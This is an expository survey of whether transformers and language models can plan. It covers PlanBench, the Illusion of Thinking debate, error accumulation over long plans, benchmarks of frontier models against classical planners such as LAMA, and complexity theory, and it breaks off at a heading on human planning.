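| Domain | Parameters | Training | Test | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, one starting stack | 25.5 million | 500 problems for each size from 5 to 40 blocks | 50 new problems per size | 100% |
| Blocksworld, several starting stacks | 25.5 million | The same | The same | 99.89% |
| Pancake puzzle | 25.6 million | 500 problems for each size from 5 to 40 pancakes | 50 new problems per size | 100% |
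| Tower of Hanoi, 1–15 discs | 10.8 million | 95% of all individual steps | Complete problems | 92% |
| Tower of Hanoi, 1–15 discs | 10.8 million | 50% of all individual steps | Complete problems | 41% |

In the pancake puzzle, the player sorts a stack by size, and each move flips some number of pancakes at the top. Futuhi and Sturtevant also tested the model on all 40,320 possible stacks of eight. It failed only on the stack that was already sorted, where it made two unnecessary flips.

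The training examples show every step of a known algorithm, such as unstacking and rebuilding in Blocksworld, so the models learned to carry out a method people had chosen and did not have to discover one. They needed surprisingly few examples. When trained on 30 problems per size instead of 500, the Blocksworld model still solved 92% of the 40-block problems, though when trained on five per size it solved none.

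The 92% for the Tower of Hanoi is harder to interpret. During training, the model had seen 95% of the steps in the test problems, and most of its errors came from arithmetic on the pointers. When the researchers replaced the pointers with a stack, from which the model always takes the top instruction, the model solved every problem with up to 20 discs, even though 15% of the distinct steps had been held out from training. The longest of these plans has over a million moves but uses at most 6 × 20 = 120 distinct recursive instructions, because each instruction names only a number of discs and an order for the three pegs.

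Another small model with the same kind of stack learned depth-first search in mazes. It failed in only one of 450 searches on new mazes. Depth-first search is a general method, but the model had learned only how to generate the next positions in a maze, so it would need new training to work in another domain.

All the Blocksworld, pancake and Hanoi tests above used problem sizes that also occurred in training. They show that a transformer can learn to carry out a long plan reliably, but they don't provide evidence of length generalization.

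### A derived limit on plan length

A thesis by Dongxin Guo, *The Deterministic Horizon*, proposes an upper limit on the plans that a transformer can produce, whatever its training. For a network with L layers and vectors of d numbers, and a domain with s states and a actions, the longest reliable plan has a length of at most about

L² log d / (log s + log a)

up to a constant factor. The reasoning treats sequential computation as a budget. Each layer passes on about log d bits, the network can make only a limited number of passes before its reasoning breaks down, and every planning step uses up log s + log a bits to name the current state and the chosen action.

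Guo applies this to Blocksworld with four blocks, which has 73 states and, by Guo's count, 12 actions. The limit in the thesis is 89 steps for a network with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The longest plans that models produced in practice had 1.4 to 1.8 steps.

The derivation starts from the premise that planning is inherently sequential because each step depends on the state before it. Carrying out a plan is sequential in this way, but finding one can often take fewer sequential steps. In a graph with 73 states, Merrill and Sabharwal's doubling method finds all connections in seven rounds, which a 32-layer transformer can complete in one pass if it has enough blank tokens. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut of polynomial size for STRIPS problems in general, so the premise may hold for the hardest problems, although it does not hold for the 73-state example.

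The limit on the number of passes is a bigger problem. With chain of thought, a transformer can simulate a Turing machine for as many steps as it has tokens, so its number of layers and the size of its vectors do not limit the length of its plans. Guo gets a limit by assuming that reasoning breaks down after a certain depth. This assumption is about the reliability of trained models and does not follow from the architecture alone. The companion paper, also called *The Deterministic Horizon*, estimates this depth at 19 to 31 steps for its main set of models, using values such as a base error rate of 2% for GPT-4o. It cautions that the bound is for error-free reasoning and does not apply directly to whether the final answer is correct.

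Guo also argues that no fine-tuning (additional training of an existing model) can overcome the breakdown, but the theorem assumes that the original model already follows the proposed law. The supporting experiment was a single training run, in which fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on 5,000 optimal solutions raised its accuracy by only 3.2 percentage points.

The figure of 89 steps depends on a constant factor that the asymptotic argument does not determine. With a factor of 1, the formula gives about 1,257 steps, and getting 89 requires a factor of about 0.07. The limit also doesn't exclude any problem in this domain. A shortest plan between 73 states can have at most 72 steps, and with four blocks, six moves are always enough, since it takes at most three to take the stacks apart and three to build the goal.

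A fifty-fold gap is consistent with an upper limit, since models may do worse than the limit allows, but it means that something else causes the failures. Guo lists five possible factors, including a mismatch with the training data and attention spread over too many tokens, and estimates that together they would lower the limit from 89 to about 31. This reduction is less than three-fold, so it accounts for about a quarter of the gap on a logarithmic scale, not roughly half as the thesis states, and leaves a factor of about 17 unexplained. Guo accepts that the formula is not a numerical prediction and defends only how it grows with the number of layers and the size of the vectors, which a single domain with four blocks cannot test.

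Other models have also produced much longer plans. In the grid worlds of *LLM-BabyBench* (2025), success fell to 50% at a plan length of about 30 actions for Kimi-K2.5, and under 7 for the Llama and Qwen models. These tasks differ from Blocksworld, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but a maximum below two steps is not a property of transformers in general.

### From small models to large ones

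In a controlled experiment, researchers know every example the model has seen, so they can establish what it learns from a given training method. A single success refutes a claim that transformers cannot learn a task, but a failure proves much less because it may depend on the training examples. On the path-star task, a model that could not search a nine-node graph learned to do so after a small change to its examples.

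Unlike the small models, large released models have read enormous amounts of text, including descriptions of planning algorithms. Many also write a chain of thought, which the theory of Sarrof and colleagues does not cover. A model that writes out the state after every action does not have to search the whole plan for the last relevant action. Developers also train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, which is close to the objective that Wang and colleagues proposed for teaching a model to combine known paths. The models that failed in the graph experiments were not trained this way.

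Size alone does not guarantee success either. Futuhi and Sturtevant tested Qwen3.5-9B, a released model about 778 times larger than their own, in the same maze-searching loop, with and without reasoning. It completed no searches and usually made its first mistake at the first step. The small model had been trained on this exact procedure and format, while the large one had only instructions and at most one example. The comparison is therefore better evidence of the value of specialised training than of the limits of what a large model could learn.

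## Tests of released models on planning problems

Critics often cite the planning failures of released models in support of the complexity argument. The theorems do not predict failure at any practical size, so these failures support the argument only if they follow the pattern that complexity would produce. If complexity is the reason that models fail, one would expect the following:

- Failures become more common as problems require more sequential steps.
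- Renaming the objects and actions makes no difference, because the problem's complexity stays the same.
- Models master domains with fast algorithms before domains that are hard for every computer.

### PlanBench and renamed blocks

The best-known failures come from PlanBench, a collection of planning problems for testing language models. Kambhampati and colleagues gave 600 Blocksworld problems in ordinary English to the leading models of 2024. They also tested a version called Mystery Blocksworld, which replaces the names of actions and facts with misleading words, such as "attack" for picking up a block. GPT-4 solved 210 of the original problems, or 35%, but only one of the renamed ones. Claude 3 Opus did best on the originals, solving 356, but solved none of the renamed ones. With a worked example added to the prompt, GPT-4 still solved only 26 of the renamed problems.

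The PSPACE-completeness of planning does not explain either of GPT-4's scores, because finding a plan of any length in Blocksworld is easy and these problems are tiny. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) notes that the problems have at most five blocks, which can form only 501 arrangements, and that no shortest plan has more than 16 actions. Renaming changes none of this, and a classical planner, which treats names as arbitrary labels, solves the same problems in both versions. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) traces renaming to 1998, when Drew McDermott introduced renamed domains into the International Planning Competition to check that planners did not depend on domain-specific knowledge.

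The PlanBench scores fit the retrieval explanation favoured by Kambhampati and colleagues much better, since training text contains many plans for stacking blocks and very few that describe the same actions with unrelated words such as "attack". But if models retrieve plans, the complexity of the planning problem is irrelevant to their scores, so PlanBench is no evidence for the group's argument about constant time per token.

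Kambhampati and colleagues also describe an experiment on graph colouring, where the task is to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same colour. Finding a colouring is NP-complete, while checking one only requires looking at each link once, so complexity should have made a visible difference between the two tasks. GPT-4 was bad at finding colourings and no better at checking them. Asking it to criticise its own answers made the results worse, because it rejected some correct colourings.

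Newer models without special training in reasoning improved on the original problems but not on the renamed ones. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports that Llama 3.1 405B did best among such models on the original problems, solving 62.6% in September 2024, and that no model of this kind reached 5% on the renamed problems, called Mystery Blocksworld.

Misleading names might do more harm than meaningless ones, so Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, replaced names with meaningless tokens, a quarter of them at a time, in the same 40 Blocksworld problems. The success rate of Qwen 2.5-72B fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40% when all names were meaningless. The model always attempted a plan, but more of its actions were malformed or impossible. With only 40 problems and an older model, this is weak evidence about the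 size of the effect. However, renaming did not change the states or shortest plans of any problem, so complexity cannot explain the decline.

### The Illusion of Thinking

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), the Apple paper that Sikka and Sikka cite in their case against reasoning models, tested the effect of problem size more directly. It used four puzzles that could be enlarged step by step. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models, each with and without long reasoning, and OpenAI's o3-mini. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, and a simulator checked every move.

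| Puzzle | Moves required | Where success fell to near zero |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, n discs | 2ⁿ − 1 | About 8 discs (255 moves) |
| Checker jumping, n checkers of each colour | (n + 1)² − 1 | About 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River crossing, n pairs of people | 11 for three pairs | About 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World, n blocks | Roughly proportional to n | About 30 blocks |

Within each puzzle, success fell as the number of required moves grew, as one would expect if sequential work were the obstacle. This pattern did not hold across puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed on a river crossing that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues note that the crossing also has far fewer possible move sequences to search than the larger Hanoi puzzles. They suspect that large river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web,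 and conclude that computational complexity alone does not show which puzzles will be hard for a model.

For Blocks World, Shojaee and colleagues used a single problem for each number of blocks, and in every one the model had to interleave two alphabetical stacks into one. A short program can generate the solution at any size, so the results have little to do with the NP-hardness of finding shortest plans.

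In another experiment, Shojaee and colleagues put a complete algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out. The models still failed at about the same number of discs as without it, and providing an algorithm for checker jumping did not help either. The difficulty of finding a plan therefore does not fully explain the failures.

### Output limits and impossible crossings

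The most common objection was that the models had reached their token limit. The first version of *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, assumed that a model had to repeat its full list of moves at every step. Under that assumption, only solutions for up to six or seven discs would fit, which was close to where the models failed. Readers pointed out that the models did not repeat the list. At the corrected estimate of ten tokens per move, the 12-disc solution takes about 41,000 tokens and fits within the 64,000-token limit, while the 13-disc solution takes about 82,000 and does not.

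Lawsen then argued that models often choose to stop early, quoting one that described the pattern instead of writing out the rest. This may explain some incomplete answers, but not wrong moves. In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues report that the first error in the eight-disc puzzle typically came after 40 to 50 of the 255 moves. By then, a list of moves takes up about 500 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues also removed the puzzles with more than 12 discs, and the failures at eight discs remained. In the Hanoi tests of *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), models had 30,000 tokens and never ran out.

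Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 discs. They nearly always got it right in under 5,000 tokens, although the number of trials was small. Writing this program is a different task from listing the moves, because the same few lines work for any number of discs and appear in many textbooks. A correct program shows that a model can produce the method, but not that it can carry out 32,767 moves itself.

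Lawsen's objection to the river crossing puzzles was stronger. The original experiment included puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat. These have no solution, but the experiment counted every answer to them as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these cases but defend their conclusion, arguing that most models already failed the solvable puzzle with three pairs.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked the model for only a few moves at a time and gave it the current position before each request. The model still began to fail at around eight discs, so a shortage of output tokens was not the only problem.

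Even within the river-crossing puzzle, the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. On solvable versions, Gemini succeeded with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four people. One pair can then ferry all the others across in 197 crossings without putting anyone in danger. Gemini did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where the solutions are far shorter but almost every wrong choice breaks a rule.

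### How errors accumulate

Accuracy could collapse at eight discs because the puzzle is complex, because its solution is long or because small errors accumulate. Complexity is the least plausible explanation, since a simple rule gives each move. Length alone is an obstacle only when the solution exceeds the token limit, which happens at 13 discs if the limit is 64,000 tokens.

Errors accumulate quickly because a single wrong move spoils the answer. If a model gets each move wrong with probability 0.1%, independently of the others, it completes the n-disc puzzle without error with probability

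0.999^(2ⁿ − 1)

| Discs | Moves | Success at 0.1% error per move | Success at 1% error per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% | About 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | About 10⁻⁴⁵⁶ | Lower still |

Each additional disc roughly squares the probability of success. On a graph of success against the number of discs, this looks like a sudden collapse, even though the model is equally accurate on every move. A sharp drop is therefore not evidence that the model has reached a limit on what it can compute.

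However, a constant error rate does not fit Apple's results. If the first error typically comes around move 50, the model gets about 2% of its moves wrong. At that rate it would solve the five-disc puzzle only 53% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost always. Claude also got past move 100 with ten discs but made its first error before move 50 with 12. Larger puzzles evidently made individual moves less reliable. Random sampling alone does not explain the errors either. When Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1 choose the most probable token every time, it failed completely at eight discs, though it had succeeded in 18.2% of attempts with sampling.

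Other experiments also found uneven error rates. *LEAD* (2026) reports that in long sequences of simple steps, errors cluster at a few hard steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that mistakes already in the context lead to further mistakes. In models without long reasoning, this effect weakened when the researchers removed the earlier steps.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used error correction to solve the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, completing all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. Their system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special training in reasoning, and made separate calls for every move. In each call, the model received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted,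 and collected more until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.

If a single answer is right with probability p and all wrong answers agree, the correct one wins by k votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the chance of a wrong move falls from one in a thousand to about one in a billion, and the probability of solving the 20-disc puzzle rises from 10⁻⁴⁵⁶ to 99.9%. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which was not quite true, since one move took 18 rounds of voting. But the error rate stayed about the same as the number of discs grew.

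Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so they tested whether the model could follow a plan, not whether it could find one. Their result shows that a system built on a transformer can carry out a million dependent steps. It also suggests why Gemini 2.5 Pro failed when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked it for only a few moves at a time. They gave it the position but no strategy, and they did not use voting to catch its errors.

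### Frontier models on competition domains

The puzzles above each have one simple solution method. Corrêa and colleagues ran a broader test, using eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. They generated 45 new problems for each domain, which reduces the risk that the models had seen them. Many were far larger than the problems in PlanBench, with up to 477 blocks. The models read each problem in PDDL, the standard language for planning problems, along with examples from two other domains. They had one attempt per problem and no tools, and the validator VAL checked their plans.

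For comparison, Corrêa and colleagues ran three classical planners with 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem. The planners were LAMA, a common baseline, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which each won a track of the 2023 competition. All systems also received a second version of each problem in which random strings replaced every name.

| System | Solved with normal names, of 360 | Solved with random names, of 360 |
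|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

In this test, a language model solved more problems than the winners of the competition. The newest model in the table dates from early 2026, and stronger ones have been released since. All of these models are transformers, and the complexity of planning has not changed since GPT-3.5, which solved none of the problems. GPT-5 solved many more problems than GPT-4.1 and, unlike it, was trained for long reasoning. One would expect such an improvement from the chain-of-thought theorems, but the two models also differ in other ways.

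The effect of renaming has shrunk as well. With random names, DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer problems, GPT-5 26% fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 6% fewer. Gemini's reasoning shows that it often recognised the renamed Blocksworld, Sokoban, Transport and Floortile from their structure. It never recognised the other four domains, yet it solved 134 of their problems after renaming, compared with 141 before, so retrieving familiar plans does not explain most of its success. But random names made it write much longer chains of thought, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536 tokens.

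The results for individual domains do not follow their complexity.

| Domain | Task | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Miconic | Carry passengers by lift | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Blocksworld | Stack blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Transport | Deliver packages by vehicle | 33 | 30 | 34 |
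| Floortile | Paint tiles in a pattern | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Rovers | Collect and send data on a planet | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto storage squares | 22 | 15 | 14 |

Sokoban, which is PSPACE-hard, has the fewest solved problems, but Rovers has almost as few, even though a planner can achieve its goals one after another. Miconic is easier still, since carrying the passengers one at a time always works, yet Gemini failed on nine of its problems. The comparison is rough because problem sizes differ between domains, and with one attempt per problem, a difference of three or four may be chance. Gemini, for example, solved four more Transport problems with random names than with normal ones. Debnath and colleagues found a clearer mismatch between complexity and performance in smaller problems. Blocksworld and Logistics both have fast algorithms, but Qwen 2.5-72B solved two thirds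 of the Blocksworld problems and almost none of the Logistics ones.

### Reasoning tokens and problem size

If chain of thought supplies the sequential steps that a single pass lacks, models should write more tokens for longer plans. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction on Gemini 3 Pro in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*. In their Blocksworld problems, the model must uncover goal blocks in separate towers and stack them. Moving each covering block to the table takes two actions, and stacking each goal block except the lowest takes two more. In one example, seven blocks cover the first goal block and three cover the second, so the shortest plan has 2 × 10 + 2 = 22 actions. Shortest plans are therefore easy to compute for these problems, although finding them is NP-hard in Blocksworld as a whole.

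Gemini used about 47 reasoning tokens per action in the shortest plan, and this ratio stayed roughly constant as the problems grew. This suggests that the model worked through the towers one block at a time, as an efficient algorithm would, since an exhaustive search would have taken far more tokens on the larger problems. Gemini solved some problems with more than 100 goal blocks, and its failures were concentrated among the longest chains of thought. At 47 tokens per action, a limit of 65,536 tokens would allow about 1,400 actions.

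Bohnet and colleagues also rewrote the problems as operations on an abstract graph, with no mention of blocks or tables. Gemini still solved large instances, but it began to fail at around 90 goal blocks and failed consistently above 150. Their summary's claim that Gemini's plans were almost perfectly optimal needs some caution, because they report elsewhere that it solved about 58% of the problems in the main series and found a shortest plan for only 21%.

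Some recent results are worse. *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, two faster and cheaper models, solved at most 20% of problems with 30 blocks when they wrote the plans themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash only translated the description into PDDL for a classical planner, it made no mistakes on problems with up to 100 blocks. The model could represent these problems correctly, so its difficulty was in solving them.

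*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) statistically analyses the answers of three model families and finds two separate abilities, which it calls operational reasoning and structural enumeration. Strength in one does not make up for weakness in the other. Structural enumeration did not improve with larger models or longer reasoning. Longer reasoning should have helped if models struggled with enumeration because they had too few sequential steps.

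### Finite tests and claims about every size

No score on 360 problems can refute the theorem that a single pass cannot decide plan existence at every size, because a system could solve all 360 and fail on every larger problem. The problems also test a different task from the one in the theorem, since only a valid plan counts as a success. A model gets no credit for recognising that a problem has no solution, which a general planner must also do. For most of the eight competition domains, people also know fast methods of finding some plan.

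A model's success can refute claims about particular problem sizes. GPT-5 found a valid plan of 1,729 actions in Miconic, which rules out a general limit of a few dozen steps on the plans transformers can produce. It also counts against the prediction that a model without tools will always do worse than a classical planner on large problems. Failure on the eight-disc Tower of Hanoi cannot confirm the theorem, because the same models might have failed even if P were equal to PSPACE, and later training might remove the failure without affecting any theorem.

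A more informative experiment would use problems with no known shortcut, such as translated Turing machines, and measure how the number of tokens a model needs grows with problem size. If P ≠ PSPACE, no model that always answers correctly can keep this number within a polynomial bound. But testing a limited range of sizes could be misleading, because an exponential function can be smaller than a polynomial over that range. For example, 2^(n/20) is smaller than n² from n = 2 to about n = 335. At n = 100 it is 32, while n² is 10,000, but at n = 1,000 it is about a billion times larger than n².

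## The comparison with classical planners and with people

If a general planner must never fail, then no computer or person qualifies. After decades of refinement, the best planning programs still fail on many test problems, and people sometimes fail on block-stacking problems with five blocks or fewer. Defenders of transformers conclude that the complexity argument sets a standard that nothing meets. Critics reply that a classical planner fails only when it runs out of time or memory, while a language model can fail even when it has plenty of both.

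### How a heuristic-search planner works

The classical planner LAMA won the satisficing track of the 2008 International Planning Competition. *The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2010) describes how it searches. LAMA starts from the initial state, applies every possible action and adds the resulting states to a queue. It then repeatedly takes the most promising state from the queue and does the same with it. It records the states it has seen so that it doesn't process any of them twice. The search ends when LAMA reaches the goal or the queue is empty.

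LAMA uses two estimates to decide which state is most promising. For one of them, it finds a plan for a simplified problem in which actions delete no facts, then counts the plan's actions. In the three-block puzzle, C starts on A, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. If the first move puts C on the table, the simplified problem takes two more actions. If the first move puts B onto C, it takes three more, because B and C must both move to the table before A can move onto B. The real problem would take four more, because B would have to go back onto C, whereas in the simplified problem "B is on C" stays true even after B moves.

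The other estimate counts landmarks, which are facts that must be true at some point in every plan. LAMA finds them by working backwards from the goals (Richter, Westphal and Helmert, 2011, *LAMA 2008 and 2011*). If all the actions that could first achieve a landmark share a precondition, that precondition is a landmark too. At the start of the puzzle, three landmarks remain: A is clear, B is on C, and A is on B. Moving C to the table achieves the first and lowers the count to two. Moving B onto C achieves the second but covers C, which has to be clear again before it can move off A, so the count stays at three. Both estimates therefore favour the right first move.

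LAMA keeps a separate queue for each estimate and alternates between them, so it can still explore a state that one estimate wrongly ranks low if the other ranks it higher. It keeps further queues for states reached by actions that seem especially useful, and gives these queues priority whenever the search makes progress. Once it has a plan, it searches again for a better one until it runs out of time or states.

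### What completeness guarantees

A planner is complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. LAMA's search is complete because a STRIPS problem has a finite number of states and the estimates affect only the order in which LAMA processes them. Unpromising states stay in the queue, so the search eventually either reaches the goal or runs out of states. Running out of states proves that no plan exists. LAMA's plans are also correct by construction, since it applies an action only when the preconditions hold and computes the next state from the action's description.

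Speed-ups can make a planner incomplete. FF, an older planner, first uses its estimate to narrow the actions it tries, which may rule out every valid plan. If that search fails, FF starts again with all the actions, which restores completeness.

None of this limits the time or memory a search takes. Twelve blocks can form about 12.5 billion arrangements. At 60 bits each (four for every block's position and one for whether it is clear), storing them all takes about 94 gigabytes. If a problem of that size has no solution, a planner that has to visit every state to prove it would need more memory than most laptops have. LAMA usually solves problems with far more states because good estimates lead it to a plan after it has visited a tiny fraction of them, not because it is complete.

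The guarantee also applies to the algorithm, not to the program that implements it, which may have bugs. Fišer and Pommerening (2023) acknowledge in *International Planning Competition 2023 Classical Tracks* that some of the planners in that competition still had bugs.

Completeness doesn't extend far beyond classical planning either. If actions can change numbers without limit, a problem can have infinitely many states. Taitler, Alford and colleagues note in *The 2023 International Planning Competition* (2024) that planning with numbers is undecidable in general, so no program can solve every such problem, even with unlimited time and memory.

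The conflict between completeness and speed is old. In *Complexity Results for SAS+ Planning*, Bäckström and Nebel (1995) wrote that the huge search space slows complete planners. They wrote that planners could avoid this by giving up completeness or by handling a narrower range of problems.

### How much the best planners solve

The classical tracks of the 2023 competition used seven new domains with 20 problems each. Planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem. Ragnarok won the optimal track by finding optimal plans for 77 of the 140 problems. The satisficing track accepted any valid plan and awarded up to one point for each, depending on its quality. Scorpion Maidu won that track with 71.9 points, but it solved no problems in Labyrinth, a domain in which a robot must escape a maze that keeps changing. One of the weakest entrants overall scored 14.1 points in Labyrinth.

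Some planners could not handle all the problems even in principle. The Rubik's Cube domain requires conditional effects, and half of the 22 entrants in the optimal track supported these poorly or not at all.

*Planner Museum* (Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues, 2026) ran 29 planners from past competitions on the same modern hardware. It tested each planner on 42 domains with 30 problems per domain, allowing 30 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory per problem. Any valid plan counted as a solution.

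| Planner | Competition year | Solved, of 1,260 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlackBox | 1998 | 42 | 3% |
| FF | 2000 | 537 | 43% |
| LAMA | 2011 | 781 | 62% |
| Saarplan | 2018 | 926 | 73% |
| Levitron | 2023 | 953 | 76% |

The best planner therefore left about a quarter of the problems unsolved. These figures depend on the choice of problems, which Lequen and colleagues scaled to be hard for modern planners. The ranking also varies between domains. In Scanalyzer, almost no planner solves more than 20 problems, but System R, from 2000, solves all 30.

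Many planners therefore combine several methods. Fast Downward Stone Soup 2023 runs 41 search configurations one after another, most for no more than a minute or two. Büchner, Christen and colleagues (2023) report in *Fast Downward Stone Soup 2023* that the planner scored 2,000 points on 2,377 difficult training problems, while the best single configuration scored 1,650. Choosing the best configuration for each problem in advance would have scored 2,073. The best available plan for a problem earns one point, so about 300 of the problems were not solved by any configuration.

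These results support the claim that no practical planner is fully general. They also show that a problem's complexity class is a poor guide to practical progress. Planning is still PSPACE-complete, as it was in 1998, but the number of problems solved on the same hardware has risen from 42 to 953.

### Why practice is easier than the worst case

Planning researchers doubted the value of complexity results long before language models. In *All PSPACE-complete Planning Problems are Equal*, Bäckström and Jonsson (2011) write that many of their colleagues found such results disappointing or even irrelevant, and that it would be unsurprising if researchers felt that "complexity theory has failed to deliver for planning". Planning in STRIPS is PSPACE-complete, even though many researchers consider STRIPS too simple to describe interesting problems. But most benchmark domains are NP-complete or easier,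 and planners often do well on them.

One problem is that the label "PSPACE-complete" covers very different planning languages. Bäckström and Jonsson prove that planning remains PSPACE-complete even in a language where checking whether an action is possible is a PSPACE-complete problem. Planning in STRIPS is also PSPACE-complete, although checking an action there only requires looking up a few facts.

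Bäckström and Jonsson propose measuring difficulty relative to the length of the plan. Suppose the question is whether the 30-bit counter has a plan within 1,073,741,823 actions. In binary, this limit takes only 30 digits, so the plan is exponentially longer than the input. Bäckström and Jonsson instead write the limit as a row of about a billion ones, which makes the input as long as the plan it allows. Measured this way, STRIPS planning is NP-complete. It is still hard, but long plans no longer count as a source of difficulty.

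The proof that one forward pass cannot decide plan existence relies on the problem being PSPACE-complete, so it does not cover the version with the long input. A single pass almost certainly cannot solve that version either, but nobody has proved that TC0 differs from NP.

Parameterized complexity offers another explanation, which is that a problem can be large while its hard part is small. It separates the input length n from a second number k, the parameter. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm solves it in time

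f(k) · nᶜ

where c is a constant and f can be any computable function. For example, if the time is 2ᵏ · n², an input of length 1,000 with k = 10 takes about a billion steps. An algorithm that took 2ⁿ steps would need a number of steps with 302 digits.

*The Complexity of Planning Revisited* (Bäckström, Chen and colleagues, 2012) analyzes the complexity of planning with plan length as the parameter. Planning in general is probably not fixed-parameter tractable, but it becomes so if no two actions set the same variable to the same value. Earlier analysis had shown only that this restricted form is NP-hard. A standard planning algorithm can exploit the restriction after a small modification, so successful planners may often be exploiting an "almost tractable" problem without their designers knowing it.

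*A Complete Parameterized Complexity Analysis of Bounded Planning* (Bäckström, Jonsson and colleagues, 2013) gives another example. If actions have no preconditions and at most two effects, deciding whether a plan of at most k actions exists is NP-complete but fixed-parameter tractable.

Bäckström and Jonsson question the use of plan length as the parameter. They prove that planning is fixed-parameter tractable whenever the number of actions stays below some fixed function of the plan length, however fast that function grows. The algorithm tries every sequence of actions. With 100 actions and a plan of 20 steps, there are 10⁴⁰ sequences, too many for any computer to try. The definition still counts this as tractable because it doesn't limit how fast the running time can grow with plan length. By this standard, planning is hard only when plans are very short and there are very many actions,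 which is the opposite of what happens in practice.

Hard problems also seem to be rare among random ones. In 1996 Bylander analysed STRIPS problems with random preconditions and effects. When there are few actions, some goal usually has no action that achieves it, so a simple check proves that no plan exists. When there are very many actions, a simple algorithm nearly always finds a plan. For problems with 1,000 facts and 10 goals, Bylander's bounds imply, ignoring constant factors, that simple methods settle 99% of them if there are fewer than about 630 actions or more than about 16,000. Hard problems are concentrated somewhere in between.

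In real problems, however, someone designed the actions for a purpose, and the resulting structure can make a problem much easier or much harder than a random one. For example, a Turing machine translated into STRIPS is extremely unlikely to arise by chance.

Competition problems are also a biased sample. In 2023, all but one of the domains came with a program that could solve the problems or a problem generator that supplied a plan, so someone already knew a method for most of the problems. Taitler and colleagues warn that the chosen domains do not represent all possible tasks. High scores therefore show that planning is often easy where people have a use for it, but not that hard problems are rare.

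### The parallel with theorem proving

Proving theorems is harder in general than classical planning, because whether a statement follows from given axioms is undecidable in first-order logic. Searching all possible proofs will eventually find a proof if one exists, but mathematicians do not use this method on open problems because the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length.

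Language models offer no such guarantee, yet in 2026 they proved results that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often mathematicians mention them in paper titles and abstracts. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved between May and the start of December, more than from 1992 to 2025. One was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved on 20 November with the company's internal Claude models.

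The change was fast. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the problems that GPT-5.2 Pro solved in January were mostly minor ones posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. One turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Theorem proving was undecidable all year, so its worst-case difficulty did not predict which theorems models could prove by the end of it.

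A proof checker provides the guarantee of correctness that the model cannot. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that translates proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The system translated the proofs of all seven target theorems from two papers on Erdős problems. People had found those proofs with the help of AI. Aristotle, a commercial system, failed on both papers after tens of hours. Lean's checker accepts only valid proofs, whoever or whatever wrote them, so it plays the same role as the validator VAL does in planning.

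The parallel has limits. Of Binder's 100 problems, 68 remained open or had been resolved earlier in the period the ranking covers. A list of successes also does not record how many attempts failed, and people chose the problems and often guided the work. The results refute the inference from "undecidable in general" to "useless on important cases", but they do not show that models can solve any particular class of planning problems.

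### How well people plan

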